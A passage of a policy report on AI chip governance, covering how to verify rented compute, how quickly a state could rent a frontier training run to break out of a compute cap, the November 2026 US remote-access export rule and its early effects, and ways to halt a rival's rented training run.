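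| Reporting by cloud companies | Partly | Yes, if reports name the parent | Partly |
| Checks on chip location | Yes | No | No |
| Power and network records | Partly | No | Partly |
| Inspection of workloads | No | Sometimes | Yes |

**Customer-identity checks** require a provider to establish who its customer is and who ultimately owns that customer. Banks have used such checks for decades. They would have been enough in the Nscale case, where the customer was a direct subsidiary of ByteDance. According to Inquisitr, the remote-access rule requires exporters and data center operators to check whether customers are controlled from China or other embargoed countries, and it also covers brokers.

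Identity checks work less well when the paying customer passes its access on to someone else, or when the provider doesn't want to know who the user is. The Malaysian data center operator that asked a Chinese developer to set up a new local company already knew who its customer was. The checks also don't show what the customer does with the chips.

Under **reporting by cloud companies**, providers would regularly tell a government or inspectorate who their customers are, how many chips each one uses, and for how long. Inspectors could then add up one customer's rentals from several providers, none of which can see the total. Reporting is much less developed than identity checks. EconoTimes mentions reporting conditions in the remote-access rule, but they apply to an exemption that covers commercial recommender systems.

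If providers reported only every 90 days, the longest interval the draft agreement allows for chip registers, a customer could begin and finish a 36-day run between two reports. Weekly reports would give inspectors some time to act, but inspectors would still have to trust the provider's figures or check them against meters and contracts.

**Checks on chip location** can use the time a chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

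maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometers away. It could be in Johor but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key to prove which chip sent it.

Location checks rely on simple physics but are not yet in general use. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025. Slow connections make the limit less precise, and a chip that is switched off cannot respond, although a large number of unresponsive chips would itself be a reason to visit. Location checks could have largely explained Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. In Norway, they would have confirmed that Nscale's B200s were where they should be, but inspectors would have learned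 nothing about ByteDance.

**Power and network records** are available for almost every data center, because utilities meter electricity and operators monitor their connections. They are good for estimating how many chips are running. For example, a cluster of 36,000 B200s would draw about 120 megawatts. Large training runs tend to keep power use high for weeks, with heavy traffic between chips but little to the outside. A public service usually draws more power when its users are awake and constantly exchanges data with them.

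These patterns are harder to interpret than to record. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large amounts of text, much as it does when serving users, and many sites run several kinds of work at once. Permitted and forbidden training can also produce identical meter readings. A small cluster like Spring's could go unnoticed in a larger building's total unless the operator meters each tenant separately.

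**Inspection of workloads** is the only method that could directly show whether a run broke the cap. Inspectors would examine records of what the chips computed and could rerun a small sample of the training to check them. Rerunning 1% of a run would take about 1% of its compute. Inspection could also expose a false declaration about the user, for example if a supposed bank were training a language model.

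It is also the least mature. Companies guard their code, data and weights as trade secrets, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily let the other's inspectors see them. Inspectors would need equipment that both governments trust and that reveals only what the agreement requires. Even then, they could check only the chips they know about.

A finished model can also contain clues. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwells in Chinese models. These may identify the type of chip, but they do not show whether a company smuggled the chips into China or rented them legally in Malaysia. Outsiders also need access to the model to look for fingerprints, and a government that had trained one in secret would have little reason to release it.

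Epoch AI notes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. This helps prosecutors but would do little to stop a breakout, since the user could already have copied the model's weights home. To notice a change within days, inspectors would need a record of each large cluster's location, customer and normal use from before the breakout began. Washington is better placed to trace Chinese rentals because it can demand sales records from Nvidia, as it did in May 2025. Beijing has no comparable power over the suppliers and cloud companies that an American laboratory would use abroad.

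## Renting a frontier training run at short notice

A buyer with no chips would probably need ten weeks to six months to rent a cluster and finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take five months to a year. These estimates rest on late-2026 prices and a handful of large deals, none of them made during a breakout. A state could easily afford the smaller run, which would cost a few hundred million dollars in rent, but it would have much more trouble finding enough matching chips in one place.

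### The rental market in late 2026

Buyers can rent accelerators from hyperscalers or from neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius. SpaceX became a major supplier in 2026 by renting out data centers in the Memphis area. Some AI startups have begun renting out servers they no longer need, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

The biggest blocks of rentable chips are under contract. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that runs until June 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic is due to pay $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity. At $11 per chip-hour, about what SpaceX charges for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the two contracts would pay to rent roughly 500,000 chips. Anthropic's contract can be cancelled on 90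 days' notice after early 2027.

The main market indexes track prices rather than idle chips, so spare capacity can only be guessed at. The head of the neocloud General Compute guessed that perhaps 1 GW would return to the market after providers cut off Chinese customers, according to InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. That would be around 670,000 H100 equivalents, probably between 1% and 2% of the world's compute, spread across many sites.

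The largest single block known to be on offer is much smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for early 2027. At 40% utilization, the chips would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 58 days.

GPU rental prices vary widely between indexes. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows that customers pay less than providers advertise. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers the newer chips.

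| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 paid, $3.53 advertised | EconoTimes, mid-October |
| H200 | $6.53 market rate, about $5 for SpaceX's block | Parekh, late November |
| B200 | $6.62 (SemiAnalysis) or $8.92 (Ornn) | InternetUA, early December |
| B200 | $9.52 | EconoTimes, November 28 |
| B300 | $10.85 | EconoTimes, November 28 |
| Blackwells at SpaceX | $10–12, down from about $15 | Parekh, late November |

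The market has loosened a little. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. But the B200 price in Ornn's index was 40% higher in early December than three months before, and the index makers who spoke to TechCrunch saw no drop in demand. A large buyer in December 2026 would find chips but would have to outbid others for them.

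Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, is probably the fastest very large rental on record. Anthropic announced the deal on May 6, 2026 and expected more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month," according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Epoch AI assumes Anthropic was using them by June 1. The reported rent of $1.25 billion a month comes to about $7.80 per chip-hour.

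Few other renters could expect to move that quickly, because the site was already running and its owner was eager to rent it out. Anthropic also said the chips would improve service for Claude subscribers, and serving a model puts much less demand on the network than training one does.

### Why a thousand small rentals are not a cluster

Ordinary training methods would hardly work on 36,000 B200s rented as 4,500 separate eight-chip servers from hundreds of providers, even though that many chips could in theory finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days.

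A large model does not fit on one server. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the weights, running averages and other working numbers. A server with eight B200s has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model of roughly 90 billion parameters. Developers split larger models across many servers, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Copies of the model trained in parallel also have to combine their updates after each step, usually every few seconds. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

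Mismatched chips cause further delays, because in ordinary training the faster chips wait for the slowest. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, summarizes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with delays when it tried to link Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away. The site's aging network and mix of Nvidia chip generations made the delays worse. SpaceX owned all three sites and employed the engineers, so a buyer dealing with hundreds of landlords would have a much harder time.

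Large clusters also need storage that can save the model quickly, and staff who can find and replace faulty chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 36,000 has a failure about every 15 minutes. Small providers may have neither the storage nor the staff. Each would also have its own contract and customer checks, so the buyer would have to repeat its cover story hundreds of times.

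### Training across distant sites

Newer methods let a few large sites train one model without constant communication. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site trains a complete copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. It then sends a hub the accumulated change to its copy, and the hub combines the changes from all sites and returns the result.

Developers can also compress the updates they send between sites. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update at 4 bits per parameter is 0.5 terabytes, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 5-gigabit link. That is fast enough if the sites synchronize every half hour and keep training in the meantime. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated 1,000-kilometer fiber links and found that 5 bits per value were enough and that each site could miss 2% of the exchanges. However, the simulated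 model had only 22,000 parameters.

The main cost is that sites which rarely communicate learn less from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so the run needs 1.5 times as many FLOP. If the loss keeps growing at the same rate, the required compute is:

FLOP needed = FLOP needed at one site × 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

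Four sites would then need 1.3 times as much compute, a thousand sites 3.8 times, and ten thousand sites six times. These figures are extrapolated from small experiments, and nobody has tested them with thousands of sites.

Later results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets each group of chips continue when another fails or falls behind. With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 after ordinary training. The system also worked with two generations of Google's chips at once, although the slower ones trailed by 18%. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a separate test across four American regions, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model more than 20 times faster than conventional methods could over the same links.

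Other groups have trained larger models, or used far more scattered hardware. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo for very slow links. *Covenant-72B* (2026) and *Agora* (2026) report runs that anyone on the internet could join. Where the number of training tokens (pieces of text) is known, a standard approximation gives the compute as 6 × parameters × tokens:

| Run | Parameters | Where the chips were | FLOP | Reported result |
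|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 independent groups | 3 × 10^22 | About equal to ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 4 US regions, 2–5 gigabit links | Unknown | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | Clusters on 1 gigabit links | Unknown | "Negligible" loss of quality |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Volunteers with 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10^23 | Competitive with similar centralized models |
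| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 run |

None of these runs comes close to the frontier. Covenant-72B, the largest with a known size, used about half a percent of 10^26 FLOP. But that is nearly half of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A buyer could reach that threshold in 13 days by renting 1,000 B200s for about $3 million, so without effective monitoring it would be very easy to exceed in a market this size.

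Large companies may be further along in decentralized training than the published results suggest. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, and Microsoft signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its own. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build bigger single sites first.

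A state renting chips for a breakout could therefore reasonably plan to train across four or eight large sites, but not a thousand small ones. It would still have to find the chips, because distributed training only pools existing ones, as RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* points out. RAND estimates Europe's operating capacity at about 123,000 H100 equivalents at the start of 2026. With all of that capacity, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 24 days, and one of 10^27 FLOP would take eight months.

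Reinforcement learning is an exception. Most of the work is generating practice answers, which servers can do without communicating with each other, even if their copy of the model is a few training steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that used more than 800 contributed machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If a forbidden project only had to add reinforcement learning to a model it had trained legally, perhaps four fifths of its compute could come from small, scattered rentals.

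### Time and cost of a rented run

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 31 million B200 hours at 40% utilization. At $6.62 to $12 an hour, renting them would cost $200 million to $370 million. Splitting the run across eight sites could raise the upper figure to about $560 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take ten times as many hours and cost ten times as much.

The larger run also needs a larger cluster. It would take about a year on 36,000 B200s, and Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first. On 120,000 B200s it would take 107 days. Colossus 1 has about as much compute as that cluster, and renting all of it for 107 days would cost $4.4 billion at Anthropic's reported rate.

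| Step | 10^26 FLOP on 36,000 B200s | 10^27 FLOP on 120,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting and clearing out other tenants | 4–13 weeks | 4–26 weeks |
| Moving the training data | Under 1 week, during other steps | Under 1 week, during other steps |
| Testing | 1–4 weeks | 2–6 weeks |
| Training | 5–8 weeks | 15–23 weeks |
| **Total** | **10–25 weeks** | **21–55 weeks** |
| Rent for the training period | $200–560 million | $2–5.6 billion |

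The low estimate for contracting comes from the Colossus 1 deal, and the 13-week figure comes from the 90-day notice period in Anthropic's contract. The estimate for the larger cluster is 26 weeks because no block of that size is known to be free, so the renter may have to wait for new chips. Moving 80 terabytes of data takes only 18 hours over a 10-gigabit link. The testing times are guesses that assume an experienced team with a working training program. SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1 suggests testing could also fail altogether.

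Obtaining a large block of chips is the bottleneck. Training can take about as long, but doubling the number of chips would halve the training time. If the chips' owner insisted on a one-year contract, 36,000 B200s would cost about $2.8 billion at Ornn's price, which is roughly ten times the rent for the training run but still affordable for a state.

### Sudden renting, advance reservations and redirected chips

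A sudden surge of renting would be hard to hide from the industry. If 1 GW is becoming available, the smaller cluster would take 12% of it and the larger one 41%. Brokers would notice a customer asking for that much at once, and prices would probably jump. But another government could infer little from a price jump alone, since ordinary demand raised B200 prices by 40% in three months.

Reserving capacity in advance costs more but shortens the breakout. A firm could lease several large clusters over a year or two, use them for permitted work, and switch them to the forbidden run when ordered. The breakout would then take little more than the 36 days of training. The leases would attract less attention because they would look like ordinary growth, and revenue from the permitted work would cover much of the rent. However, the leases might put the firm over a strict compute cap, unless the cap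 excluded rented chips.

A company can redirect chips that already serve users without signing a new contract, so nobody outside the company has to know at first. A 10^26 run would need a cluster less than 3% the size of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, which was about 2.9 million H100 equivalents. The chips would have to be in a few well-connected sites, and some clusters built for inference lack the necessary network.

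A company could also borrow chips only when users are asleep. Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with just 2 billion parameters, starting with four groups of chips and adding up to twelve more at intervals. The extra chips cut training time by 38% without lowering the model's scores, while with ordinary training they cut it by only 20%.

### Whether renting is the fastest route

The United States almost certainly wouldn't need to rent compute for a frontier training run at short notice. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers can deliver about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second in 8-bit training at 30% utilization. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about four days and a run of 10^27 FLOP about 39 days. An American company that controls such a data center could finish the smaller run before it could sign a new rental contract.

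Renting abroad would mainly improve an American firm's chance of going unnoticed, but it would delay the run by weeks. If inspectors monitored the big American sites, the firm might try to rent from foreign owners in countries outside the agreement. On the earlier central estimate, foreign firms owned about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in third countries at the end of 2025, so the cluster for a 10^26 run would take about 5% of them.

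China has fewer good alternatives, but new rentals would probably not be its fastest route to 10^26 FLOP either. Huawei's data center in Horinger has about 103,000 H100 equivalents, which would finish the run in 28 days at 40% utilization or 45 days at 25%. A Chinese firm that already leases a large cluster in Malaysia could start nearly as quickly.

For a 10^27 FLOP run, renting looks more attractive. Horinger would need more than nine months, even at 40% utilization, while a new cluster of 120,000 B200s might finish in five if a provider had one ready. Chinese firms would struggle to find such a provider under the remote-access rule. Even before the rule, they faced queues, small allocations and shared hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. Firms that had rented Blackwells told the Wall Street Journal that renting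 them was expensive and awkward.

China might do better by installing chips it could import. In November 2026, 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, more than twice as many as China would need to match the larger cluster. If Chinese companies had buildings ready with enough power and networking, they could install and test the chips in perhaps a few months and then train under Beijing's control.

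## The American rule of November 2026 on remote access

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed an American license to provide advanced chips to any data center abroad that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Data centers that already have the chips need a license to start or continue serving such customers. "Large" means more than about 333 B200s, so the rule covers every Chinese-rented cluster in Southeast Asia whose size is publicly known. Existing rentals have until February 2027 to get a license, so most of the rule's effects are still to come, but chip sellers have already become stricter than the rule requires.

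### The gap in export law

For years, American export law did not treat renting out a chip as an export. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through a grid or cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting foreign customers use a program on an American server was not an export if they could not download it.

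Both opinions are years older than the H100. By the 2020s, they allowed a Malaysian company to rent a Chinese laboratory servers that Nvidia could not legally sell to it. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained in June 2026 that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy," according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). He and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had just introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

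BIS had, however, required licenses for purchases of advanced chips by Chinese companies abroad since November 2023. The diffusion rule later folded this requirement into a broader one. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed as well. On May 31, 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement still applied, so exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Genuine data center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice." The guidance did not mention remote access.

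Congress had started to address rentals directly. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would require foreign entities to get a BIS license before using a controlled item over a network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The Senate received the bill on January 13 and referred it to its Banking Committee. congressdocket.vercel.app's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no later action. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and it went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

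The November rule does much of what the House bill would do, but the bill would regulate remote access itself, while the rule regulates the export or transfer of a chip when someone involved knows that Chinese companies will use it remotely. A chip that stays in the United States is not exported, so the rule apparently does not stop an American cloud company from renting it to a customer in Beijing. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed the old exception for cloud computing but not abandoned it.

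### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the text, rather than BIS, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Under an executive order, BIS now calls all AI "super intelligence," so the "super intelligence semiconductors" in the rule are ordinary AI accelerators.

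The main requirement applies worldwide. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of compute. The requirement also covers compute for companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The Malaysian data center that asked its Chinese customer to register a local company could hardly have claimed ignorance. Exporters and data centers must also check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

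Under the **ultimate-parent test**, a customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance counts. A Chinese customer cannot easily get around the rule by using a broker from a third country, because the rule also covers indirect access. A startup that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore would apparently not count as Chinese if it had no Chinese parent, even if its engineers and investors were still in China.

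Linked data centers count as one. Otherwise an operator could split a large cluster among several buildings and keep each below the threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as ones networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

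The Bureau of Industry and Security is less clear on whether two unrelated Chinese tenants in the same building count together toward the limit, because it refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies." A cautious operator would add them up, since a ByteDance cluster and an Alibaba cluster of 200 B200s each would together exceed the limit.

**Changes of use** also require a license. Suppose a Malaysian company imports 2,000 B200s for local banks and a year later wants to rent them to a Chinese laboratory. The company would need a license first, even though the original export was lawful. So would a later owner who had no part in that export. This provision matters most for a breakout, because a country preparing one would want to redirect chips that were already installed.

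**Existing services** get 90 days. A data center that was already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." That is a serious threat to Aolani, which plans to install tens of thousands more chips, but it would matter much less to an operator that had all the chips it wanted and was about to leave the business. The 90 days are also long enough for a company that already had 36,000 B200s to complete two training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

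Under a second requirement, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, and companies need one to transfer chips within any of those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. It can add more countries, and it says governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

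American companies and their subsidiaries do not need this second license if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Johor without one, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply. The first requirement still applies to American companies, so Microsoft would need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP in Johor to ByteDance.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users. BIS judges that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be very useful to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. The accelerators that train a recommender can generally train a language model too, and the data center's staff might not notice which one a customer is training.

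### How much compute the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840 and a B200 has 36,000, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the 16-bit speed of hardware at that threshold, 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, the hardware would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years.

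The chips that Chinese companies are known to rent or have planned to rent are well above this level:

| Cluster | Chips | Million TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | Perhaps 2,400 H100s | 38 | 3 |
| Spring (ByteDance), Norway | About 2,000 B200s | 72 | 6 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 B200s | 83 | 7 |
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 B200s | 1,296 | 108 |

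The threshold looks sensible for export control. A Chinese bank or university can still rent a few hundred chips abroad without involving the US government, but a laboratory cannot rent enough in one place to train a frontier model.

The American threshold of 12 million TPP would be far too loose to limit training under a compute cap. A cluster just below it has 47 times as many chips as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored facilities, and could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days.

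The threshold will also allow more capable models over time, unless BIS lowers it. If the FLOP needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will need about 4 × 10^24 in three years. The same 333 B200s could then train it in under five months. Small clusters may not benefit fully from this trend, but even half the improvement would greatly increase the capability that a fixed threshold allows.

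A customer could also rent just under the limit from several unrelated data centers. By the earlier estimate, splitting a run across eight sites requires about 1.5 times as much compute. With that overhead, eight clusters of 333 B200s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week and 10^25 in ten weeks, but 10^26 would take two years. Matching ByteDance's planned cluster would require 108 such rentals.

Data centers that train one model together over a network would arguably count as linked. But the license requirement depends on what the parties know, and each operator might see only its own customer using a legal number of chips. BIS would have to combine information from all the operators to detect the joint training.

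### The first effects

Nvidia had begun to limit its partners' Chinese business before the rule appeared. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that partners would have to reserve 51% of their capacity for non-Chinese customers. Nvidia's limit is far looser than the government's threshold. Under it, a neocloud with 48,000 B200s could have rented almost 24,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 70 times what the rule allows without a license.

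Sellers have reportedly gone much further since then. Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would not supply any if Chinese companies would rent even part of the capacity. The report relies on two unnamed people, and neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department immediately commented. If it is right, sellers are refusing legal business, since a data center may still rent 300 B200s to a Chinese company without a license.

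The sellers' caution makes commercial sense. A seller cannot easily check how a data center will divide its chips a year from now, and it could be liable if it had reason to suspect a violation. It loses little by turning away buyers with Chinese tenants, because many other customers are waiting.

The refusals affect only future deliveries, but some chips already in Asia are being sold too. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Even 10,000 B300s would be only 2% or 3% of ChinaTalk's median estimate for what Chinese companies rent abroad. Most operators may be waiting to see whether they can get a license.

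Asian data center operators are seeking American buyers. The exclusion for American companies probably encourages this, because a Malaysian operator needs a license to sell its chips to another Malaysian company but not to an American one. Some of the region's compute would then pass from Chinese to American users without the chips being moved. If a later cap counted compute by user, the rule would already have raised the American total and lowered the Chinese one.

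B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. Lost Chinese demand is a plausible cause, but a fall of that size is weak evidence for it. Rents for the slightly older B200 rose sharply over the same period, so other customers seem willing to rent much of the compute that Chinese companies give up.

Beijing responded on November 17, the day after BIS announced the rule. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of arbitrarily interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," as 蔺 (2026) reports in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*.

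The threat came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*), so it may have been partly a bargaining position. In June, after the May guidance, the ministry had urged Washington to stop its "discriminatory measures" (Global Times, 2026, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*), but it had not threatened countermeasures.

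### Objections and replies

Lawyers dispute what the rule implies about earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about their legal status "significant but contestable." If some of those arrangements were already illegal, the data centers' owners could face penalties for deals that seemed lawful at the time.

The companies have a strong defense in the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, which placed cloud computing outside the export regulations. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls," which already required a license for exports "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. One could argue that servers bought specifically for a Chinese tenant were "for" that tenant all along. This reading seems strained for a data center with many customers, but it is more plausible for a cluster bought only after ByteDance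 signed up. The 90-day period lets operators apply for a license instead of shutting down, but it does not settle whether they broke the law before.

Another complaint is that BIS has written a broad rule without showing that it can enforce it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the agency gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries and doesn't explain how much diversion new licenses would prevent beyond what better enforcement of existing rules would. The Megaspeed case supports this criticism, since BIS already had the power to stop chips from going to China and the first charges still took about two years.

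Enforcing limits on rentals could be harder still, because a rental leaves no customs record. An operator could hide a Chinese tenant by reporting another company as the user, and BIS would need someone inside the data center, or access to its accounts, to prove the report false.

Supporters can reply that the rule works largely through companies that need more American chips. BIS does not have to inspect every building if sellers turn away suspicious customers to protect their own business, and sellers started doing so within about a week. The rule also makes operators and owners responsible for what happens after delivery, which they could previously treat as someone else's problem. This should deter large neoclouds with expansion plans, but it will do less to deter a small company created for a single project, which is the kind a government planning a secret breakout would use.

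Critics also argue that the rule will push Chinese companies toward Chinese chips. A laboratory that can no longer rent Blackwells has to adapt its software to Huawei's accelerators, and its spending helps Huawei improve them. Washington would also lose a source of influence, because in a crisis it can restrict a Chinese laboratory's access to Nvidia chips much more easily than to Huawei's.

In the short term, this objection is weak because Huawei cannot make enough chips. Chinese companies would probably buy whatever Huawei could supply even if they could still rent abroad, so the rule mainly reduces their compute without adding much to Huawei's sales. The objection becomes stronger toward 2030. If investors expect the restrictions to last, they have more reason to finance Chinese chip factories, and China would eventually have more of its training compute at home, where the United States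 could not cut it off or easily count it.

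## Cutting off a rival's rented compute in a crisis

The remote-access rule gives existing Chinese rentals until February 2027 to get a license, which would be far too slow to stop a 36-day training run. Suppose a compute cap were in force and Washington suspected a Chinese laboratory of a forbidden run in Malaysia. Only the data center's operator, its landlord or the Malaysian government could stop the run in time. They could do so within hours, but past suspensions of cloud services suggest that they would often take weeks to decide. Those cases also suggest that a customer with any warning would save its work. None of them interrupted a training run, so they are an uncertain guide to what would happen in a breakout.

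### Four ways to stop a run

| Measure | Who must agree | Likely time | Can the customer save the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator closes the account | Operator or its landlord | Minutes to carry out, days to months to decide | Yes, if it has sent copies home or gets notice |
| Host state orders a shutdown | Host government, perhaps a court | Days to weeks | Probably, unless police arrive without warning |
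| Supplier withdraws software and repairs | Supplier, under pressure from Washington | Months | Yes, and it could probably finish the run |
| Chip deliveries stop | Washington and the sellers | No effect on the current run | Yes |

The operator can disable a customer's accounts or disconnect the network within minutes. An American cloud company would probably do so soon after an order from Washington. A Singaporean neocloud would first check whether its contract allowed it to drop the customer. Washington could threaten to put the neocloud on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would bar it from buying advanced American chips without a license. A Chinese cloud company would presumably refuse, which would leave the decision to the landlord or the host state.

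Landlords have already responded to that kind of pressure, but slowly. In late November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and its units on the Entity List. DayOne, which rented 18 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia to a Megaspeed unit, began telling its lenders on November 24 that it was ending the contracts, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). It plans to finish within 90 days. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 18 megawatts could run about 9,000 B200s. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, 63 times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

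**The host state** can send police or have the utility cut the power, whatever the contracts say. Malaysia reacted to the blacklisting almost at once, advising data centers on November 24 not to host, lease space to or serve seven blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). But this was only advice, and it did not make DayOne move in less than 90 days. Indonesia has gone further. According to a headline carried by ChinaTechNews, police raided Megaspeed's Indonesian unit in early 2026 at Washington's request and found unused racks and no Nvidia chips.

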